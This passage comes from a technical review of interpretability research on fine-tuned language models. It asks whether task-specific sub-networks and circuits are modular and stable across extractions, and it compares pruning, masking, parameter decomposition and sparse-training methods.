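| Domain | 3 components | 5 components | 16 components | Share of the gain from the token that ends the answer |
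|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 92% | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

Five of the 408 components recovered over 90% of the gain in medicine and law. But most of the gain in those two domains came from learning to end the answer at the right point. On GSM8K, where learning when to stop accounted for only 6% of the gain, the gain was spread much more widely across components. The few components may therefore carry a simple change of format more than any knowledge of medicine or law.

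The models' accuracy also suggests that fine-tuning added little new ability. On MMLU, accuracy was 22.7% before fine-tuning and 23.9% after, while guessing gives 25%. On PubMedQA it rose from 40.4% to 54.1%, but the specialist answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions, and always answering "yes" would have scored about the same. On GSM8K it rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. These experiments therefore locate a change in the probability of the reference answers.

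High recovery also doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed only those components. An activation in a late layer of the specialist depends on every changed weight before it, so patching in that activation can also bring in the effects of changes in earlier layers.

Tracing where a gain flows produces a ranking of components. Showing that a set of components recovers the gain requires patching them together, because their separate effects may not add up. If component u affects the output only through component v, patching either one may recover the same gain, and adding their scores would count it twice. Khan and colleagues found a similar overlap in weights. Copying either the first or the second half of the layers from the name-randomised version of Laya into the other version recovered about two thirds of the reduction in name-following, so the two effects add up to more than the full reduction.

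Training the gain locally is harder still. A patch inserts activations that a fully fine-tuned model has already computed, whereas a small trainable update has to produce them itself. Asiaee proves that, under certain conditions,

loss(local update) ≤ loss(specialist) + L · (d1 + d2)

where d1 is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the specialist, d2 is the average distance between the outputs of the local update and the patched model, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. A good choice of components can make d1 small, but d2 depends on what the update is able to learn.

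To test this, Asiaee trained LoRA adapters of equal size in different layers. On GSM8K, adapters in the layers chosen by patching averaged a loss of 1.31, slightly worse than the 1.28 for randomly chosen layers and the 1.23 for adapters spread over all layers. Even the best adapters recovered only about 88% of the gain, whereas patching all 408 components recovered all of it. On the other two domains, the layers chosen by patching did slightly better than the random ones, but by less than the variation between seeds. The comparison is not quite fair to patching, since the layers were chosen by their attention heads' rankings even though feed-forward blocks had ranked highest.

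Patching works much better in some models than in others. *Represented but misread* (2026) moves internal states between base and post-trained models that judge a statement. Inserting the post-trained model's states at the statement alone into the first half of the base network recovered up to 82% of the improvement from post-training in OLMo 2, but at most 19% in Gemma 3 4B. Inserting the base Gemma model's states into the post-trained one removed almost all of the improvement. The changed states were therefore necessary in Gemma but far from sufficient, presumably because post-training had also changed how later layers use them.

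### Why reuse is not modularity

If fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms, the heads that matter for a task in the fine-tuned model θt are good candidates for the heads that matter in the pretrained model θ0. Fine-tuning may still have added others, as it did in the entity-tracking circuit. It can also make a weak mechanism easier to find. But showing that a mechanism existed before fine-tuning doesn't show whether other tasks depend on it.

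The heads behind the four kinds of hint existed before post-training, and all four biases rely on them. A researcher who extracted a sub-network for each bias would find that each one reuses existing heads and that the four are barely separate. The entity-tracking circuit may be shared too, since training on arithmetic improved it. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the 72 heads were enough to track entities, so their test doesn't show what else Llama-7B would lose without them.

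A reused mechanism can also be fairly separate. When Gupta and Gupta removed the heads for following a passage, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 6.76 on that task and by only 0.35 on the memory task. Removing the heads for memory lowered it by 6.79 on the memory task and 1.90 on the other. Each removal mainly damaged its own task, which is evidence of modularity that the stable list of heads does not provide. But the experiment covered only two tasks, and other tasks might need either set of heads.

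Training XLM-R inside shuffled masks made arbitrary heads specialize in a language, so a separate sub-network isn't necessarily inherited from the pretrained model.

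## Do repeated extractions find the same sub-network?

Sub-networks from repeated extractions for the same task usually share more parts than chance would predict, but they also differ in many parts. In BERT, two sub-networks for the same task can be only slightly more alike than sub-networks for two different tasks.

If a module belongs to the pretrained model, extractions with different random seeds, data samples and pruning methods should find much the same parts. The exception is a model with redundant copies, like the two-unit network in which either unit could end up in either mask. The meaning of a disagreement also depends on what changed between runs. A new fine-tuning seed changes both the weights θt and the mask, whereas a new seed for a mask search on frozen weights changes only the search.

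Agreement between extractions doesn't prove modularity. A head that every task needs will survive in every run, and a procedure with no randomness will return the same mask each time, even if the model's weights are random.

### The overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two independent masks each keep a fraction d of a network's parts. They share a fraction d², and at least one of them keeps a fraction 2d − d², so the expected overlap is

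IoU = d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)

Two masks chosen independently at random have an expected IoU of about 0.11 when each keeps 20% of the parts, 0.33 at 50% and 0.82 at 90%. An IoU of 0.82 between two masks that each keep 90% of a network therefore shows no agreement beyond chance.

Raw IoU can also make agreement look weaker than it is. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared thousands of circuits that different analysis settings produced for the same task in GPT-2 small. Their average IoU was only 0.14, but two random circuits of typical size, 200 of the model's 32,491 connections, would have an IoU of about 0.003. Differences in circuit size also lower IoU, as they did for the addition and multiplication masks.

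The baseline also has to be calculated layer by layer, as with shuffled masks. If both masks keep 90% of the parts in half of the layers and 10% in the other half, the formula gives an expected IoU of 0.33 for the whole network. The layer-by-layer calculation gives 0.69, because on average 41% of the parts would be in both masks by chance and 59% would be in at least one.

### BERT fine-tuned with five seeds

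In 2020, Prasanna and colleagues compared three kinds of sub-network in fine-tuned BERT. The "good" ones consisted of the parts that survived pruning. The "random" ones were the same size but made of randomly chosen parts. The "bad" ones consisted of the parts that pruning had removed, plus enough randomly chosen survivors to match the size of the good ones. The researchers scored each sub-network directly after pruning, then reset its weights to their pretrained values, fine-tuned it and scored it again.

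The table shows the results of pruning whole heads and feed-forward blocks for three tasks: MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive).

| | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| Good, after pruning | 76% | 83% | 84% |
| Random, after pruning | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| Bad, after pruning | 60% | 63% | 62% |
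| Good, retrained | 80% | 89% | 87% |
| Random, retrained | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| Bad, retrained | 80% | 77% | 86% |

The good sub-networks clearly outperformed the bad ones before retraining, but afterwards the bad ones matched them on MNLI and nearly matched them on SST-2. So a sub-network's ability to learn a task after pruning is weak evidence that it was special. The choice of sub-network mattered more when Prasanna and colleagues pruned individual weights. On MNLI, the good sub-network reached 84% after retraining and the bad one 62%.

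The bad sub-networks overlapped with the good ones, though. On MNLI they kept 55% of the weights, but pruning had removed only about 45%, so nearly a fifth of each bad sub-network had to come from the good one. Prasanna and colleagues avoided this overlap in a test with much smaller sub-networks. They kept only the heads and blocks that had survived under all five seeds, and compared them with equally small sets of the parts least likely to survive. After retraining, the two did about equally well on MNLI (76% and 77%), but on QNLI the consistent survivors reached 83% and the others 57%. Some tasks evidently depend on particular parts of BERT, at least when few parts remain.

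The good sub-networks also changed from seed to seed. Prasanna and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between seeds on which heads survived. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks.

In their MNLI experiments, each run kept 95 of the 144 heads on average, and two runs shared about 71, for an IoU of about 0.60. Two random sets of 95 would share about 63, for an IoU of 0.49. If each layer kept its usual number of heads, they would share about 64. But a stable group of 40 heads survived in all five runs, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

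But much of this agreement was not specific to MNLI. The MNLI sub-networks shared about 62 heads with those for QNLI and 64 with those for MRPC, a paraphrase task. Masks of these sizes would be expected to share 56 and 59 by chance. Runs on different tasks therefore shared 5 or 6 more heads than expected by chance, compared with about 8 more for two runs on the same task. Most of the heads that survive more often than chance may be useful for many tasks.

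The distribution of importance scores helps explain the instability. At any stage of pruning, most heads had low scores, and Prasanna and colleagues concluded that the procedure could have removed any of them about equally well. Small differences between fine-tuning runs could then determine which heads it removed. The researchers took the instability as a sign that the masks depend more on the random initialization of the output layer than on how useful particular pretrained weights are for a task.

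### Twelve sub-networks of one model

The variation in BERT could have come from fine-tuning, because each seed produced a different model. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) ruled this out in *The Heuristic Core* by extracting many sub-networks from a single fine-tuned model.

They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and froze it. They then learned masks over its attention heads and feed-forward blocks with 12 random seeds, training each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions. They replaced each removed part's output with its average. None of the masks removed a feed-forward block, so the sub-networks differed only in which heads they kept.

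A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also used HANS, a test set on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply that the president advised the doctor, and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the actor ran.

With half of the parts removed, all 12 sub-networks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On HANS they differed greatly. Accuracy on the sentences with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and a sub-network that did well on one kind of sentence could do badly on another:

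| | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Sentence with "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Sub-network 5 | Within about 3 points | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Sub-network 8 | Within about 3 points | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Matching the model's accuracy on a task therefore doesn't identify one sub-network. Sub-networks 5 and 8 would both pass a sufficiency test on MNLI, but a researcher's conclusions about what the model can do would depend on which one they had found. Neither reproduces the full model, which does far better than both on swapped sentences. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed 70% of the parts, accuracy on MNLI was still 74% to 76%, but the pruned model had lost nearly all its ability to resist the shortcut.

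The same nine heads appeared in all 12 of the larger sub-networks and all 12 of the smaller ones. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the model contains several separate solutions that compete during training, because we would then expect the sub-networks to have few heads in common. If the smaller masks had been random, we would expect about 0.00008 heads to be common to all 12. That baseline ignores differences between layers, but even if every mask had drawn all its heads from the same half of the layers, we would expect only about 0.16 common heads.

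Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend to words that occur in both sentences, which the shortcut requires, and most of the others attend to neighbouring words or to the token that separates the sentences. The nine heads were already present in sub-networks extracted before the model began to do well on HANS. As the model improved, the smallest sub-network that could match it on HANS grew. This suggests that the model added heads to an existing core. If it had switched from one large solution to a more compact one, the sub-network should have shrunk.

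Ablation showed that the additional heads depend on the core. Removing one core head from the full model lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4% but reduced MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing three core heads lowered accuracy on swapped sentences to 3.6% and on MNLI to 80.4%. The core on its own follows the shortcut, yet the full model avoids the shortcut only when the core is intact. Deleting the core as a self-contained "shortcut module" would therefore make the model worse on the cases the deletion was meant to fix.

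A second BERT model, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, had eight core heads, five of which were also in the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words before any fine-tuning, but did not test this. If they are right, the stable part of these sub-networks comes from the pretrained model and serves more than one task, so it is not a separate module for either task. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also contained sub-networks that performed similarly on MNLI but differently on HANS.

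### How much circuits vary between runs

Recent studies of circuits find similar variation in models that nobody has fine-tuned for the task. These circuits are sets of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling with replacement, and repeated the search on each one. The average IoU between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated fresh datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

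Changing the method could have a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for one task, with three edges in common. However, the circuits from the resampled datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so some of the disagreement between circuits comes from comparing ones that don't explain the model well.

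Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of unstable circuits. The estimate may be noisy, in which case more data or a better method would help. Or the circuit may be non-identifiable, meaning that several circuits fit equally well and even unlimited data could not single one out. Their results contain clear evidence of noise. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing an edge varied across inputs by about half its average size, and a common fast approximation raised this variation to more than the average.

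Other work also suggests that noise contributes to the differences between extractions. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a more accurate way to score edges. The circuits it found on different samples overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average IoU of 0.97 between runs with different seeds for 100 image classes. This result shows that a procedure can be made repeatable, but not that the circuit it returns is the only one that would work.

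Better estimates would not remove all the variation. Wu and colleagues also extracted a circuit for each individual prompt and found that different sentence templates used different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb agreement templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. An average over many templates could therefore look stable while mixing several circuits, which may be why paraphrasing had a fairly small effect in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

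Very small networks provide direct evidence of non-identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and others, who checked every candidate circuit in small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits made no errors, and their number grew quickly with network size.

Repeated extractions can disagree about which layers matter, not just about a few interchangeable edges. Mahale asked whether each circuit for the same task in GPT-2 small lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Part of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Two circuits of equal size disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the circuits did carry information about the model, but two analysts with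 reasonable settings could easily place the same ability in different layers.

### Different parts, same function

A defender of modularity can reply that more than one set of parts may perform the same function. If a network contains several routes for the same signal, different pruning runs may keep different routes and still preserve the same computation. Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply.

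One study tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, later sees the beginning of it again, and has to produce the word that came next. The study extracted 75 circuits, using words of different frequencies and three separate samples for each frequency band. In the largest model, pairs of circuits for the same band had an average intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.39, compared with about 0.014 expected by chance. In the smallest model, the average was 0.80.

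These differences barely affected performance. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the sample used to find another circuit for the same band, its accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own sample. Equal accuracy alone would not be enough, as the 12 sub-networks of BERT show, so they ran further tests:

- **Transfer:** They took the edges found for only one frequency band and added them to the edges common to all bands. The additional edges helped on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
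- **Shared core:** In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuit's accuracy.
- **Exchange of activations:** They replaced the model's internal state on one prompt with its state on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time.
- **A known difference:** They trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests correctly found a difference there.

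The last test is essential, because otherwise the methods might be unable to detect separate mechanisms at all.

Removing a circuit from the full model almost always reduced accuracy to zero. If the model had contained complete, independent copies of the mechanism, another copy should have kept working. The circuits seem more likely to share a necessary core and differ in the connections around it. BERT's heuristic core has a similar structure, but in BERT the parts outside the core changed what the sub-network could do.

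The reply may not hold as well for harder tasks. Copying a word leaves little room for different strategies, and Makou and colleagues ran only some of the tests on a second task, subject-verb agreement. Mahale found almost no agreement in function between circuits for the same task (kappa of 0.015). The two results may differ because Makou and colleagues repeated one method on new data, while Mahale also changed the method, the measure of success and the size of the circuit. To support the reply for a particular model, researchers would need to show that different extractions give the same answers, including the same mistakes, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

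Stability can also vary between functions in the same network, as it did for "inside" and "number" in *Break It Down*.

Studies of task-specific sub-networks therefore need to compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated extractions for the same task. Makou and colleagues made this comparison for frequency bands and found that the IoU between bands differed from the IoU within a band by only 0.01 to 0.03. If two masks for task A have an IoU of 0.4, an IoU of 0.35 between masks for A and B is weak evidence of separate modules.

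Repeated extractions can also strengthen the ablation test. A single mask for A may leave out parts that the model can also use for A, so a researcher could extract several masks, remove every part that any of them kept, and test B on what remains. If the model still performs B well, but does much worse on B when the researcher instead removes a random set of the same size, matched by layer, the separation doesn't depend on which sub-network a single pruning run found.

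## What does a separate fine-tuning run for every task cost, and what could replace it?

Fine-tuning separately for every task takes a lot of computing, but searching for the masks can take far more. The more serious problem is interpretation, because each run produces a different model, so the sub-networks have no common set of weights in which to compare them. Several other methods use a single set of weights, though each has drawbacks.

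### The computing bill

Suppose a study fine-tunes a model for each task with several random seeds, then tries several mask settings on every fine-tuned model. The total cost is

tasks × seeds × (fine-tuning + mask settings × mask training)

where "fine-tuning" and "mask training" are the costs of one run of each. With 20 tasks, 3 seeds and 24 mask settings, the study needs 60 fine-tuning runs and 1,440 mask runs. If the two kinds of run cost about the same, fine-tuning accounts for only 4% of the total. That is a reasonable assumption for masks over individual weights, since mask training also sends every example forwards and backwards through the whole model and adjusts one number per weight.

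Separate runs add up quickly, even for small models. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 mask settings with three seeds each for 34 combinations of subroutine, model type and starting weights. At about one hour per run on a single graphics card, the search took about 2,448 GPU-hours, or 102 days on one card. The main results took about 300 more GPU-hours.

Masks have a clearer advantage in storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so 20 fine-tuned copies take 320 GB. Twenty masks at one bit per weight take 20 GB, plus 16 GB for the shared model. This saving applies only to finished masks, because the search for a mask has to store a logit for each weight at much higher precision.

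### Comparing parts of different models

When a model is fine-tuned separately for each of twenty tasks, each of the 190 task pairs compares two different models. An overlap score can therefore count an attention head as shared even if it matches repeated names in θA and punctuation in θB. The score can also miss a function that both models perform in different heads.

All the runs start from θ0, so many heads probably keep their roles, as those in the entity-tracking circuit did. But a researcher can't assume this for every pair of tasks. Ablation doesn't help either if each fine-tuned model can no longer perform the other task.

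Researchers also have to choose the tasks in advance, which Lepori and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. If a model divides its work in a way that doesn't match the chosen tasks, the masks may not reveal that division. Researchers also can't use the method to study an ability that has no training set.

### One set of weights, one mask per task

The simplest replacement is to leave the pretrained weights frozen and learn a mask for each task. This removes the 60 fine-tuning runs and can shorten the search. With only one model, a researcher could search for the best settings once per task (480 runs), then repeat them with three seeds (60 more). All the masks apply to the same weights, and the earlier frozen-weight results show that task-selective parts can appear this way. The method still needs a list of tasks, and it can miss an ability that the model can't yet express in the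 required form.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise another objection to learned masks. A mask search usually tests a sub-network only with the rest of the network completely removed. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the mask can drop both, even though removing either one alone would shift the output by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it very unlikely that sub-networks found this way would survive a more demanding choice of ablations.

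One compromise is to fine-tune a single model jointly on all 20 tasks, then freeze it and learn a mask for each task. Three seeds need three fine-tuning runs instead of 60, but each run has to cover 20 datasets, so this may save little computation. The main benefit is that one model can do every task, so researchers can ablate the sub-network for either of two tasks and measure the effect on both. Lepori and colleagues similarly trained a network on a compound rule and compared the masks for the rule's two subroutines within that network.

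However, the masks then describe the jointly fine-tuned model. Joint training may have made tasks share parts they did not share in θ0, or stop sharing parts they did. The sparsity-penalty study found that the choice of penalty alone can greatly change the outcome. Adding a twenty-first task also requires another fine-tuning run, which changes the weights under all the existing masks.

### Scores from a few passes

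Importance scores avoid mask training as well. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, scored the feed-forward neurons of models specialized for mathematics or code. They ran each model on 800 prompts from its own task and 800 from each of two others, question answering and everyday conversation. The score for a neuron is

S = (mean activation on the task − mean activation on the other tasks) / standard deviation

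This takes one forward pass per prompt and no gradients, but it measures how active a neuron is rather than what it contributes. Siam and colleagues compare a neuron with activations of 0.5 on the task and 0.8 elsewhere to one with 0.1 and 0.4. If their activations vary equally, the two neurons get the same score, although the first is five times as active on the task.

The score also depends on the text used for comparison. Siam and colleagues left code out of the comparison for mathematics, and mathematics out of the comparison for code, because the two skills may share structure, so their scores can't show whether mathematics and code use separate neurons.

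Removing whole experts can take equally little compute, because one pass over some task text shows which experts the router activates. But an expert can contain neurons for several tasks, and, as in the translation study, heavy use of an expert for one task doesn't show that it is unnecessary for the others. Most models that researchers have studied with masks, including BERT, have no experts to remove.

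### Splitting the weights without naming tasks

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts without needing a list of tasks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and looks for lists of the same length that add up to it, only a few of which matter for any one input. Storing these full-length lists takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less memory because it splits each weight matrix into simpler matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

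They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each product U_c V_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads one direction in its input, V_c, and writes one direction to its output, U_c. The remainder, Δ, ensures that the parts add up exactly to the original matrix. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask value

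m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed wholly or partly. Some values of r_c are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Training penalises both changes in the model's output and high importance values. In the example with +3 and −3, the optimiser could remove just one of the two parts, so both would have to count as important.

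Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 mattered for any one token. A researcher could then define a task's sub-network as the subcomponents that matter on its text. All the sub-networks, even those for tasks nobody had thought of beforehand, would come from one list for one unchanged model. The subcomponents in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so a mask over whole heads would not isolate them.

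The computation required doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but it is high to begin with. Training took 400,000 steps, and the published dimensions of the network that estimates importance imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as in the model it is used to explain.

The description is also incomplete. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The "unimportant" subcomponents were also not always safe to remove. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, it was 40.2.

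A successful decomposition does not by itself prove that the model is modular, because the method assumes that different inputs use different parts and favors descriptions in which few parts are active. Decompositions of the same model from different seeds also agree only partly. The average similarity between their closest matches was 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions, where 1 means identical. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that needs several subcomponents can be split among them in many equivalent ways.

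### Decomposing only what one kind of text uses

A version that takes less compute decomposes only the parts of the model that matter for a chosen kind of text. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) applied it to the same four-layer model, choosing CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They trained on CSS and general text at the same time. The subcomponents had to reproduce the model's output on CSS without the remainder Δ, which handled the computation used only for general text.

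This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. By the test of sufficiency, these subcomponents look like a specialized sub-network.

Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not simply ablate them all to erase the model's ability to write CSS. They looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS but rarely on general text. Some had narrow roles, such as recognising indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these one at a time worsened the model's predictions on CSS without changing its predictions on other languages. The model therefore has some parts specific to CSS, but its ability to write CSS also depends on many parts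 it uses elsewhere.

The training needed to include general text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had applied the ordinary method to isolated prompts, which, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out, leaves the parts arbitrary on all other text. They compared both approaches in a 12-layer model that completes the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". Both approaches reproduced the completions. But removing the subcomponents found without general text also badly damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text, whereas the targeted method let them erase either completion with almost no side effects. A mask search that uses examples of only one task could have the same weakness.

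They then swapped the output directions of a few subcomponents, and the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". The training had never rewarded swappable subcomponents, so this result is good evidence that the subcomponents carry those associations in the original model.

The choice of text still affects what the method finds. In the four-layer model, the two import lines gave 77 subcomponents, but the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same lines. Parts that are always active together in such narrow data can merge into one. The method can also miss duplicate copies of an ability. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to do the same copying task in two separate layers, and the method missed many of the subcomponents. They found preliminary signs of the same problem with CSS. A developer trying to erase an ability completely could therefore leave a working copy behind.

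### Training a sparse model from the start

Another approach is to train a model whose parts are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. One of their circuits needs only 12 units and 9 connections to predict whether a Python string closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

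*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Such models can't show how an existing model is organised. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and think they will probably never match the most capable models.

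To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with small "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In one sparse model, they changed the unit that records the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the same information in a form that the bridges can translate, but this doesn't show that it processes the information with an equally small circuit.

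### When pruned models still need retraining

Retraining is still useful when the goal is a small model that works well. Siam and colleagues removed between 5% and 35% of the feed-forward neurons from their mathematics and code models, starting with the least task-specific. The larger mathematics model hardly needed repair after losing 10%, since its score fell only from 94.5% to 92.2%. After losing 35%, all four models were much worse, and two epochs of fine-tuning with LoRA restored part of the loss:

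| Model | Original | 35% of neurons removed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
| Code, 7 billion | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Siam and colleagues also removed the *most* task-specific neurons first. Performance on the task collapsed completely once about 10% were gone, while question answering and conversation stayed relatively stable. This is evidence of specialization, but the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because they measured the other tasks by how similar the answers stayed to the original ones. They did not fine-tune the collapsed models, so the recovery in the table doesn't show whether the models could have regained the task without those neurons.

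A pruned model's low scores on written answers may also exaggerate how much ability it has lost. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its average score on multiple-choice tests fell only from 69.3 to 64.3, but on tests that require written answers it fell from 22.3 to 0.8. Small disturbances can change which token the model writes, and every later token then builds on the error. The models that Siam and colleagues pruned often got stuck repeating themselves, and fine-tuning made this much rarer. Some of the recovery may therefore come from restoring the models' ability to write stably rather than their ability in mathematics or programming.

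If a smaller model scores well enough after retraining, the compression has worked, wherever the recovered performance comes from. But recovery is weak evidence of where an ability was before pruning, because the retraining data can teach the remaining weights to do the task in a new way, unless the retraining is too short for that.

Recovery isn't specific to the task used for retraining. Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi (2025), in *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer*, pruned pretrained vision models using data from one task and found that the models kept their performance on others. They could also restore performance on the other tasks by fine-tuning on the first. They suggest that after extensive pretraining, mostly the same weights are unimportant for all these tasks, so retraining on one moves the model back towards weights that suit the others.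 If so, a sub-network that recovers well on task A may simply be a good general model.

Failure to recover is also hard to interpret. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes removing the 10% of neurons with the largest weights from two ResNet image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, and stayed there through 20 epochs of retraining. The networks recovered from losing any other group of neurons. A slightly narrower network can normally learn CIFAR-10 from scratch, so the failure doesn't show that only the removed neurons could hold the ability. The removal may have left these networks in a state from which training could not progress.

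Putting back the original weights, as Zhang did for the circuits of single image classes, is a better test of location because the network can't learn anything new. Restoring another class's circuit also undid more of the damage than restoring random sets of units, as we would expect if classes share parts of their circuits.
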